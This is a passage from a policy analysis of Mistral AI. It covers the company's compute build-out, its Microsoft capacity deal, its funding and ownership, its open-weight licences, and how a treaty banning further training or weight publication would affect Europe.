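Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in Sweden. IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) adds the 23 MW there to the 44 MW near Paris, for a target of 67 MW. Mistral would need to triple that within about a year to have 200 MW by the end of 2027. Microsoft's order, discussed below, may account for some of the difference.

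Campus AI is much larger and much less certain. Mistral is planning it with Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. A first stage of 96 MW could grow to 200 MW, and the whole campus would have 1.4 GW. That is more than the 1 GW Mistral wants for itself by 2030, so presumably others would use much of the site. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives the company's goal as "up to 1 GW".

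The Paris site has 13,800 chips for 44 MW, or about 310 per megawatt. At that ratio, 67 MW would power about 21,000 chips, 200 MW about 63,000 and 1 GW about 310,000. Later chips will each use more power but also do more computing per watt. If the Swedish €1.2 billion buys only the 23 MW, a gigawatt at the same price would cost around €50 billion. Mistral's September funding round brought in €3 billion, so I would not read the 2030 goal as a forecast.

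### Renting chips to Microsoft

Mistral wants its customers to pay for much of this. It is asking large companies to commit to buying several years of computing power, in what it calls European Compute Units, so it can build sites that no single customer would support.

The biggest commitment so far comes from an American company. On 21 July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to use part of the capacity Mistral is building in Europe, for AI development and for Microsoft's cloud services. Mistral will install thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models to its own customers, and the two companies will look for business together. ChannelNews' *Microsoft prêt à engager plusieurs milliards de dollars* points out that Microsoft is not buying more of Mistral's shares under the agreement. Neither company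 has disclosed the exact amount, the length of the contract or how much capacity Microsoft has reserved.

Without that last figure, it is unclear whether the deal leaves Mistral with more or fewer chips for its own research. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to finance a large site, and Mistral may be able to keep part of what it builds. But Mistral can't train its models on chips while Microsoft is using them. Lample admits that a shortage of computing power has kept Mistral from releasing models more often, so it is a little odd that the company is renting out chips. Most likely, it needs the revenue to build anything on this scale.

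AI developers have begun selling computing power to one another as chips have become scarce, and Anthropic made such a deal with Musk's SpaceXAI in May, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. Mistral's own sales mean that the megawatts in its announcements overstate what its researchers will get. So does its 1 GW goal, because customers and research would share that capacity.

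The agreement also makes Europe's computing power harder to count. A French company will run the chips in Europe, but an American company will use them. They would count as European under a treaty that assigned chips to states by location.

### Nvidia as supplier, partner and rival

Every training chip mentioned so far is Nvidia's. Mistral used Nvidia's chips for Large 3 and Large 4 and will use them near Paris and for Microsoft. Nvidia also helped to build Mistral Compute, the cloud service through which Mistral rents out chips, as VentureBeat reported at its launch. Nvidia's engineers worked on the open-source software that runs Large 3, and a compressed version of the model uses a number format native to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia holds shares in Mistral and is a partner in Campus AI. It is also a competitor, though not a very threatening one, because it publishes its own open-weight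 models, called Nemotron. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 23 on the same version of the Intelligence Index on which Large 4's preview scored 38.

This closeness probably helps Mistral. Nvidia earns more if many companies buy its chips, and has good reason to want a strong European customer alongside the American giants. But Mistral sells its customers independence from American technology while depending on American chips itself. When asked about this in June, Lacroix said he expected alternatives to appear and promised to help them, but that for now Mistral was "getting control where we can". A European data centre protects customers from being cut off by an American cloud provider, but the American government could still block exports of the next generation of chips to Mistral.

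Mistral could keep training for some years on the chips it already had, but it would fall further behind with each new generation. The move from H200 to Blackwell accounted for most of the threefold gain in speed between Large 3 and Large 4.

### Mistral's clusters beside the others

The table shows how long different clusters would take to carry out 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and no other work. The last row refers to the AI gigafactories, large shared data centres that the European Commission wants to support with public money. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) envisages up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. I assume these chips would be as fast as Blackwell chips.

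| Cluster | Chips | Peak operations per second | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, for Large 3 | 3,000 H200 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 965 |
| Mistral, for Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 9.5 × 10^18 | 305 |
| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 GB300 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 84 |
| xAI, for Grok-3 | 100,000 H100 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 29 |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 12 |

With all the chips at the site near Paris, Mistral could repeat the training of Large 4 in two or three weeks and pass 10^26 FLOP in under three months. If half the chips went to customers, passing 10^26 FLOP would take nearly six months. In absolute terms, Mistral's models are therefore likely to use considerably more training compute in 2027 than in 2026.

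Mistral's computing power looks worse when compared with its competitors'. The Paris site would need about 13 months to match the computation xAI did for Grok-3, and xAI had that cluster in early 2025. Since then the largest companies have built much more, up to a million GPUs according to Lample. He has an interest in making Mistral's competitors look huge, because that makes Large 4 more impressive. His figure also probably covers all the GPUs these companies own, including those used to answer customers' questions, whereas the 3,800 GPUs were a single training cluster. Even so, IO+ reports that OpenAI's Stargate project alone plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure in four years, and it valued Mistral's projects at a little over €4 billion.

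The Chinese labs are much closer to Mistral. Two to three times Mistral's cluster would be roughly 8,000 to 12,000 chips, and the Paris site has 13,800. If Lample is right about the Chinese labs and they added no more chips, Mistral would overtake most of them once it filled the Paris site. They will add more, but a well-funded company can make up a difference of this size.

Europe as a whole has about 5% of the world's AI computing power. One proposed target would raise this to 15%, which would require Europe to more than triple its capacity because the world total is growing. If world capacity doubled while Europe was building, Europe would need six times what it has now.

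The gigafactories would help, but all five together would have 500,000 chips, the middle of Lample's range for a single large competitor, and universities, start-ups and companies would have to share them. If governments gave one gigafactory entirely to one developer, that developer could match the training compute of Grok-3 in under two months. Europe's ability to train a very large model therefore depends less on Mistral's own sites than on whether governments are willing to pool the computing power they pay for. Arthur Mensch told the French National Assembly in May 2026 that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a vassal of the United States, Qubit reports. Mistral would profit from such a building programme, which gives Mensch a reason to press for it, but data centres do take years to plan, so work on them has to start early.

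### Can better methods replace chips?

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, told Journal du Net that the difference in training comes from the ability to scale up, which depends on computing power. But he thinks Mistral has mastered the other parts of training, and that its own techniques let it match or beat rivals' capabilities with much less compute.

The techniques concern reinforcement learning. Mistral built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of practice environments, each isolated from the others, so it can keep adding tasks as long as it has the chips to run them. Mistral also says it has new learning algorithms and relies less than its competitors on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

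The comparison with China is the easiest part of the claim to test, and it holds up badly. Lample's "two to three times" refers to the number of chips, but Qubit, citing Stock's interview with Reuters, reports it as a difference in computing capacity, which isn't the same thing. American export rules have long restricted which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so many of them probably train on older or slower ones. A lab with 2.5 times as many chips as Mistral, each running at 10^15 operations per second, has exactly the same peak speed, so Mistral would have used fewer chips but no less compute.

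The Chinese models that beat the Large 4 preview don't suggest a large advantage in computing power either. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists their sizes. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters, somewhat fewer than Large 4, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion. If the two Flash models were trained on as many tokens as Large 4, they would have needed only about a third of its pre-training compute.

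A decent reply is that small models often learn from larger ones through distillation, and the smaller model's parameter count doesn't reflect the compute used to train the larger one. If Mistral used little distillation, its model started at a disadvantage. But MiMo has about as many total parameters as Large 4 and still beats it comfortably, and I don't see how one could conclude from this that Mistral is two or three times as efficient as its Chinese rivals.

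Mistral's record looks better against the Americans. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by two-thirds each year. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would then reach the leader's current level after log 20 / log 3, or about 2.7 years. If the American models of spring 2026 took roughly as much compute as Grok-3, Large 4 used about a twentieth as much and matched them after about half a year. So either Mistral is very efficient or something else is helping it.

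Probably both are true. A follower can read what others have published, study the open models from China and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. It also knows that the result is possible, which helps a lot in deciding how to use a small cluster for two months. The leaders use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments that never become products. The Chinese labs reached Large 4's level a few months sooner under similar conditions, so much of this advantage is available to any follower. Mistral would lose nearly all of it if it caught up, because it would have nobody left to follow.

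After the preview, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks on the same cluster, using at most about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This raised its score on terminal work by 13 percentage points, according to Mistral, but its score on the Intelligence Index by only one point. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved mostly what Mistral trained for. Maier rightly calls Mistral's talk of further rapid improvement a forecast, not a result.

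Discovering better methods also takes chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A small lab can therefore still have good ideas, but it will have more trouble with those that may have to be tested at large scale before anyone knows whether they work.

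A better training method makes up for a lack of compute only for a while. The results of training depend roughly on a developer's compute multiplied by its efficiency. A company with a twentieth of its rival's compute has to be twenty times as efficient to match it, and has to maintain that advantage to keep up. Some of Mistral's methods will become known as staff change jobs and as others study its open models. If a rival adopts a method that doubles efficiency, it gets twice as much out of its much larger cluster.

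### When the leaders' models help to build the next ones

The leaders may now be pulling away because AI is speeding up their research, not only because of their chips. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

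The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also concerns tasks with a clear goal, which are easier for AI than deciding what to work on. Still, METR had no commercial reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is consistent with the finding.

If the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't, the lag grows. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's pace doubles, and the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. The follower is then at the level the leader passed nine months earlier, so the lag is now nine months. After two years it is 15 months. The lag also understates the problem, because after the first year the follower would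 need another 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level.

Mistral can also speed up its work with AI, since it can buy AI coding tools and its own model is good enough to help. But the leading companies can use their best models for research before releasing them, or withhold them altogether. Qubit reports that in June, American export restrictions led Anthropic to block foreign users from its strongest models for some weeks. Research by AI also takes a lot of computing power, because every agent that writes code or runs an experiment occupies chips. A company with several hundred thousand GPUs can run many more of these agents than Mistral can, while also training larger models.

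If both companies doubled their pace, the lag would shrink from six months to three because each month would contain twice as much progress, but the gap in capability would stay the same. Mistral's new chips near Paris may well double its pace. That would stop the gap from growing against a leader that has already doubled its own pace, but it wouldn't close it.

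## Who finances and owns Mistral

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion from investors since 2023. American venture funds led its first three funding rounds, and the manufacturers ASML and Samsung led the last two. The three founders run the company, but nobody has published whether they could outvote their investors.

Mistral's ownership matters for a treaty because Europe can only give up what it controls. If a foreign shareholder or government could direct Mistral's research, Europe would have less to give up than the company's models suggest. Shareholders outside Europe would also bear part of any financial loss from a treaty.

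### Five funding rounds and a bank loan

The amounts in the table come from Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, and most of the dates come from Mistral AI. *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026) traces the lead investors, and Fortune (2025) gives the 2024 valuation.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
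| Seed | 13 June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed, US | – |
| Series A | 11 December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz, US | about $2 billion |
| Series B | 11 June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst, US | €5.8 billion |
| Series C | 9 September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML, Netherlands | €11.7 billion |
| Loan | March 2026 | $830 million | seven banks | – |
| Series D | 8 September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung, South Korea | over €21 billion |

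The last two valuations include the money just raised, so the rise from €11.7 billion to €21 billion overstates the gain for earlier shareholders. Without the new €3 billion, investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion, 54% more than a year before. The Series D investors received about 14% of the company (€3 billion of €21 billion). The stakes of earlier shareholders who didn't buy more shrank by a seventh.

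The loan pays for the data centre near Paris, and the lenders include BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole, according to Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA*. Banks earn only interest however valuable Mistral becomes, so they lend where they can foresee repayment. A data centre suits them because customers sign multi-year contracts and the chips keep some value if Mistral fails. A failed training run leaves nothing to sell, but shareholders can accept that risk because a successful model could multiply the value of their shares.

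Arthur Mensch testified under oath to French deputies in May 2026 that a gigawatt of computing power costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in about $20 billion a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The difference helps to pay for training.

At the same ratio, the 44 MW site near Paris would cost $440 million a year and bring in $880 million, leaving $440 million. Mensch put Mistral's research and development spending at €1 billion this year. The site would cover well under half of that, even if every chip served customers rather than training models. With 200 MW, Mistral's goal for the end of 2027, the margin would be $2 billion a year. But Mensch's ratio assumes a company operating at roughly gigawatt scale, and smaller sites probably earn less.

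### ASML's 11%

ASML invested €1.3 billion in the Series C and received about 11% of Mistral "on a fully diluted basis", which counts shares that employees and others have a right to acquire. ASML (2025) said the companies would explore using AI models in ASML's products, research and operations, to give its customers faster development and better-performing chip-printing machines. It also mentioned possible joint research.

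The investment gave ASML a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which went to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. ASML describes the role as advisory. Clubic reports that Dassen has no veto but does have direct access to strategic discussions, which no other minority investor had obtained.

Less is public about what ASML and Mistral have done together. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, Dassen tells shareholders that Mistral's model supports software coding and so plays "a pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems. That describes a customer using a coding tool, which is useful but is not joint research.

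ASML bought shares again in the Series D, for an undisclosed amount. It would have needed to invest about €330 million, 11% of the round, to keep its stake at 11%. If it had bought nothing, its stake would have dropped to about 9.4%.

Washington can limit where ASML sells its machines, but that does not give it a say in what Mistral trains. Clubic doubts that ASML protects Mistral's independence, because ASML's most advanced machines contain parts subject to American export controls and Washington made ASML stop deliveries to China. This overstates the restrictions, since Dassen reports that sales of ASML's older type of machine in China were stronger than expected in 2025.

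### What the other investors bring

Samsung plans to use Mistral's AI to improve its chip manufacturing, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that Mensch told Bloomberg the deal "opens the door for further collaboration". Samsung's stake is undisclosed but must be well below 14%, since Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 22 other investors in the same round. Nvidia, one of those investors, has much more influence through its chips than through its shares.

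The American venture funds invested early. Mensch told the deputies that he would have been delighted to take European funds, "but there weren't any". He sees the cost of taking American money as mainly economic. A venture fund's managers keep part of its profits, which goes to the United States. The rest goes to the fund's investors, some of whom are European.

Public investors bring contacts and customers as well as money. Clubic reports that Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, was an early backer of Mistral and has taken part in every funding round. *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI*, a Politico report by Ереро that appeared in Bulgarian, recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Emmanuel Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies. Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. By the time Nvidia and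 Mistral announced their infrastructure deal in June 2025, BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales had expressed interest.

Macron leaves office in spring 2027. In November Mensch told an audience in California that he had met most of the candidates to succeed Macron and that Mistral was not the president's "personal project", according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026).

Luxembourg became a shareholder in September and was already a customer. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral was deploying its software across Luxembourg's central administration, on a larger scale than in France's.

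The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the Series D, has about €5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, and chose the investment firm EQT to manage it. The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act, so it now regulates a company that its own fund partly owns. It would have a similar conflict of interest if it helped negotiate a treaty that limited Mistral.

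### Who could outvote whom

Mistral AI's *Legal Notice* describes the company as a simplified joint-stock company. French law gives such companies wide freedom to write their own rules on voting and management, so a shareholder with 10% of the capital may have more or less than 10% of the votes. Mistral has not published how votes are divided among its shareholders.

Each of Mistral's three founders held at least 8% of the company in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). The true figure was probably close to 8%, because Bloomberg put each founder's fortune at $1.1 billion, which is 8% of the $13.7 billion valuation. Together they would have held about 24% then and about 21% after the Series D. Clubic gives the founders 35.5% and French shareholders as a whole 62.6%, but it cites no source, and its figures are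 hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's.

Mensch testified in May that venture capital firms, apparently meaning the American ones, held less than 30% of Mistral. In November he said that most of its investors were in Europe. No known shareholder is close to a majority. A 21% stake would not give the founders a majority either, so if they can outvote everyone else, they must have extra voting rights or reliable allies. Mensch also mentioned that Bpifrance has a board seat, but he was answering a question about Campus AI, the planned data-centre complex, and may have meant that project's board.

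A deputy asked Mensch whether the Americans could buy Mistral. He answered that potential buyers do ask, but the company refuses because its mission is to stay independent. Whether it can keep refusing depends on who controls the votes. The French state can also review foreign investments in strategic sectors. Clubic thinks this protects better against a sudden takeover than against ten years of gradual dilution, and cites the British chip designer ARM as a warning. However, ARM is a poor example of dilution, because the Japanese group SoftBank bought the whole company in 2016, and a government can see that kind of deal coming and stop it. Dilution leads to foreign control only if one buyer, or several acting together, accumulates enough votes.

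A stock market listing would settle much of the question of who owns Mistral, because the prospectus would have to disclose the main shareholders and any special voting rights. Mensch said in November that Mistral was preparing to list, though not this year, and called Europe the natural place for it. He had earlier told the Financial Times that a listing would "guarantee our independence down the line", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. A listing would let the venture funds sell their shares without the whole company being sold, though anyone, including Americans, could then buy those shares.

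### Three tests of "European"

People who call Mistral a European capability can mean three things:

1. The company has its seat in Europe and is subject to European law.
2. Europeans control it.
3. It can do without inputs from outside Europe.

Mistral is European by headquarters and governing law. It is registered in Paris and trained Large 4 in Europe. If France signed a treaty, it could enforce the treaty against Mistral no matter who held the shares.

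Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, wants a stricter test. She told the deputies that a legal entity "vaguely established" in a country should not count as a sovereign cloud provider. She said a provider's data should also be beyond the reach of American laws such as the Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports that some of Mistral's services still ran on American companies' servers in February, so not all of its business would have passed this test then.

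Mistral probably passes the test of control too. Its largest identified outside shareholder is Dutch, and no foreign investor is known to have a veto. Mensch suggested also judging control by where a company reinvests its research money. Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, whereas when a foreign company fully controls a European one, he said, the revenue goes back to the foreign company's headquarters.

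Mistral depends on inputs from outside Europe. Mensch told the deputies that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without non-European suppliers. Chips are the main reason, but he also cited capital. He said that nobody in Europe's capital markets could finance a site like Campus AI, where an Abu Dhabi fund is a main backer and Mistral has only a tiny stake.

Hardly anyone would pass the third test, though. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on chips made in Taiwan with ASML's machines. Mensch therefore prefers to think of sovereignty as leverage, because a country that sells something others need is harder to cut off. ASML gives Europe some leverage, but using it would be slow and would hurt Europe too. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, existing chip factories would keep running for a while, and the eventual shortage would affect Mistral along with everyone else. A US halt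 on chip sales to Mistral, by contrast, would hurt only Mistral and its customers. Washington showed in June that it was willing to do something similar, when it made Anthropic block foreign users.

Europe could therefore promise in a treaty to stop Mistral's largest training runs, but the United States could prevent many of them without one.

### Revenue and capital beside its rivals

Companies like Mistral usually report a run rate, which is the last month's sales multiplied by 12. Mistral's was above $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, so it was selling a little over $33 million a month. Mensch aims for $1 billion by the end of the year and said in September that he expected to exceed that. If the run rate climbs steadily to $1 billion, actual sales for 2026 will be about $650 million to $700 million, which is less than Mistral's research budget.

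Mensch, quoting from memory, said about 75% of Mistral's revenue in May came from Europe, and 30% from France alone. He said public customers provided about 20% of software revenue, half of it from the French public sector. Governments are important to Mistral's image as a sovereign supplier, but companies provide most of its revenue.

OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is about 35 times Mistral's. Anthropic has raised around $100 billion in 2026, according to The French Tech Journal, which is nearly 30 times Mistral's Series D. In February, Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $14 billion, 35 times the $400 million that Mistral reported the same week. A treaty that froze companies at their present size would leave Mistral at a few per cent of the size of either American rival.

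Money explains less of the gap between Mistral and Chinese labs. Z.ai raised roughly $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, about a sixth of Mistral's Series D, yet its GLM-5.3 scores higher than Large 4. Mensch told the Financial Times that the new money would give Mistral an amount of compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". If he is right, a shortage of money will no longer explain much of why Mistral trails them.

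### Research laboratory or hosting business?

FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues in its headline that the €3 billion puts Mistral in a different line of business. Others had worried about this in August, when Mistral announced that it would build computing power mainly for inference (running finished models for customers). It also began to sell access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Renting out chips and reselling a Chinese model can make it look as if Mistral has stopped trying to build the best model.

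Mensch answered that Mistral exists "to train models and to scale them" and that the round was for this purpose. He defended GLM-5.2 as a choice for customers, who could use it with regional controls on their data. In its announcement, Mistral promises to "significantly expand" frontier research, but it also lists infrastructure, sales and international growth, and does not say how much each will get.

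Mistral released Large 4 within two months of the announcement, so it had clearly not given up on large models. It also budgets more for research than it earns, which a company that only wanted to host models would have no reason to do. Some of the €1 billion research budget presumably goes to smaller models and customer software, though, which do little to bring Mistral closer to the frontier.

The sceptics have a better case on how Mistral sells. Mensch calls industrial AI one of Mistral's main strengths. In Asia, the company wants to compete with Chinese developers by having its engineers work directly with clients, according to UA.News' *French AI company Mistral opens Singapore headquarters*. Customers who pay for this support need a good model, but often not the best one. ASML and Samsung want better factories and machines, and a model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough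 for that.

The €3 billion would pay for about three years of research at the 2026 level or, at Mensch's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, about 70 MW of computing power over five years. Mistral can't pay for both without loans or large customers like Microsoft.

In February Mensch said that Mistral's chips serve customers by day and train models at night. This works as long as customers use the chips less at night. If they start to run AI agents around the clock, Mistral will have to choose between selling the night hours and training on them, and it will owe its lenders interest either way.

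## What open weights change about giving up a capability

Anyone with eight suitable graphics processors can already run Mistral Large 4 without Mistral's help. A treaty could not undo that, because nobody knows where all the copies are. Europe could still give up the next model, or the right to publish it. How much Europe would lose by doing so depends on what Mistral's published files contain, who relies on them, and whether Chinese models would do just as well.

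### What Mistral publishes and what it keeps

"Open-weight" describes Mistral's models more accurately than "open source", the term people often use. A strictly open-source model comes with what outsiders need to rebuild it, including a full account of its training data. With open weights, outsiders get only the finished model, and with closed access they get neither the model nor the means to rebuild it.

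Mistral AI released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work and that its author cannot revoke. The company described this as open-sourcing the model. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026), it published the weights of both the pre-trained and the finished model but no training data, training code or technical paper. Liesenfeld (2025) calls this "open-washing" and argues that without documented data nobody can properly evaluate the model or test whether it complies with the law.

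Like Mistral, most developers publish a model's weights without full details of its training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable releases for its September 2026 assessment of open AI, and Tech.eu reports that none came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium went further than Mistral and published the weights, data and training code of a model it had trained on public supercomputers.

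A company that downloads Mistral Large 3 can run and adapt it, but it can't work out from the weights how to train Large 4. The ability to make the next model stays with Mistral, in its staff, software, data and chips. Europe could lose that ability under a long ban on training, even if it kept every model it had already made.

Large 4 has its own licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which is a modified version of the MIT licence, another short and permissive licence. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* explains that users may run, change, adapt and sell the model. According to Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026), Mistral requires a separate agreement only from companies that host the model for others, not for internal use or for products that build the model into a specific function for end users. A bank could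 therefore use Large 4 in its customer app for free, but a hosting company could not offer it among its models without Mistral's consent.

Mistral has changed its policy on who should pay for its models several times. It introduced a non-commercial licence with its coding model Codestral because other companies were building profitable products on its models and Mistral sometimes got nothing from them. Its first Large models came with a research licence, but Large 3 was free for everyone.

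Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, even for versions of the model modified by third parties. Such a company can ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's servers. ASML could not have run a model under this licence on its own machines without paying, but it can do so with Large 4. Mistral has in effect stopped charging large users and started keeping out rival hosts, which makes sense for a company spending billions on data centres.

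Mistral also lets customers have copies of some of its closed models. It kept the weights of Medium 3 private in May 2025, but Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, points out that customers could install the model on their own machines with four or more GPUs. A treaty on releasing weights would have to specify whether giving customers a copy under contract counts as a release.

### Why Mistral gives its models away

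Mistral's main argument to customers is control. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* quotes Mistral's promise that banks, manufacturers and governments can run the model "without exposing their most valuable knowledge" to outsiders. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, has also warned that companies selling closed models can observe their customers' business processes, and that some have used this to compete with their best customers. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* considers his arguments valid but notes that he is promoting his own business.

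Some evidence suggests that holding the weights helps. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab further trained an open model on the judgements of Bridgewater's investors. They reported that it was 84.7% accurate on financial documents, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, so it warrants some caution. The model was Qwen3, which is Chinese, so the result supports Mensch's case for open weights but not his case for Mistral.

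Publishing weights also helps Mistral gain users without a large sales force. A developer can download a model, try it and recommend it to an employer before anyone at Mistral knows about it. Hugging Face, the site where Mistral posts its weights, has 13 million users, and a third of the 500 largest American companies use it. But it also hosts 2.5 million public models, so offering a free download doesn't guarantee attention. Users who never pay also don't finance the next model, which is presumably why Mistral keeps rewriting its licences.

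The argument that matters most for a treaty is that open weights make access permanent. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that publishing the weights guarantees that nobody can ever cut off access, since copies will exist all over the internet. In Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*, Mistral argues that companies and states should not depend on a supplier that could switch off their cyber defences at will. The interruption of access to Anthropic's models in June gives customers reason to take this seriously.

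The guarantee also covers Mistral's own decisions. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the company deprecated the hosted version of Large 3 on 31 October 2026, eleven months after its release, and directed developers to Large 4. Customers who rely on Mistral's servers will have to move at some point, but those who downloaded the weights can run Large 3 for as long as their hardware lasts.

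### Large 4 on the day after a ban

Suppose states agree to stop all further training of advanced models but leave existing models alone. Every copy of Large 4 would keep working as before. The same would be true if states instead allowed training but forbade developers to publish weights stronger than those already available, though different people would lose out.

| Who | After a ban on further training | After a ban on publishing stronger weights |
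|---|---|---|
| Companies that run Large 4 themselves | keep the model, get no successor | keep the model, have to rent its successor or hold it under contract |
| Mistral | loses its next models and, in time, its research team | keeps training and selling, loses its promise that nobody can cut customers off |
| Researchers and small firms that use free weights | keep today's models | keep today's models, cannot inspect or adapt later ones |
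| Chinese developers of open models | lose their next models | lose their main way of reaching foreign users |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | lose their next models, keep their lead | lose very little |

Mistral would lose the most from a ban on further training. In October it told Journal du Net that it planned a major update to Large 4 within two months, and that the update would be the basis for its models in the months after that. A ban in force by then would have stopped the update. Engineers who train large models would start to leave, and Mistral would struggle to rebuild the team if the ban ended five years later.

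Users would lose less than one might expect, because a halt would also stop their models from becoming obsolete. Large 3 lasted eleven months because better models replaced it. If nobody anywhere could train a better model, Large 4 would stay as competitive as it was on the day the halt began. Its knowledge would become outdated, but it could still look things up, and developers could keep improving the software around it.

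Whether customers could still adapt the model depends on how the treaty defines training. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a company that trained Large 4 on 100 million tokens of its own documents would need 6 × (5.2 × 10^10) × 10^8, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 30,000 times less than the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Mistral may have used up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP in the last three weeks of training before it released the weights. Such a limit could therefore stop Mistral's upgrades but not its customers' adaptations, while a ban on all training would stop both.

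Europe would lose much less capability under a ban on publishing stronger weights, since Mistral could keep building models and selling access to them. Mistral might even earn more, because customers who wanted the newest model could no longer run it for free. But it would lose what most distinguishes it from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the treaty let customers install models under contract, as they can with Medium 3, large companies could still hold their own copies, and the loss would mainly affect researchers and small firms. If it didn't, everyone would depend on Mistral's servers for the stronger models. Washington could not simply order those servers shut, because they are in Europe, but customers would have no protection if Mistral raised its prices or went bankrupt.

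States could also try to ban the use of models that are already public. They would have some success with Large 4, because it needs expensive hardware and any company selling access to it has to advertise. Law-abiding European companies would stop using it, but copies elsewhere, or on the machines of people willing to break the law, would keep running. The ban would therefore end Europe's legitimate use of the model while removing only part of the danger.

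A government that considers a model too dangerous to publish has to act before the weights are out. But if negotiators announce when a ban will start, developers have a strong reason to publish their best models just before that date. A treaty that took two years to negotiate could therefore increase the number of strong models in circulation, unless governments agreed on an interim rule.

### Safeguards on a model that anyone can change

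Stock told Reuters that once a model is released, "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He meant this partly as a selling point but acknowledged that anyone can then use the model. Mistral took several precautions before the release.

From 6 October, customers could use the preview of Large 4 only through Mistral's servers, where the company monitored requests and automatically blocked malicious ones. Leading security companies and state authorities got a separate version with fewer restrictions to test what the model could do. Three weeks later, Mistral published the weights. According to KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tried Large 4 for finding flaws in software and analysing security logs, and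 Orange Cyberdefense, Cisco and CrowdStrike are working with Mistral on similar uses.

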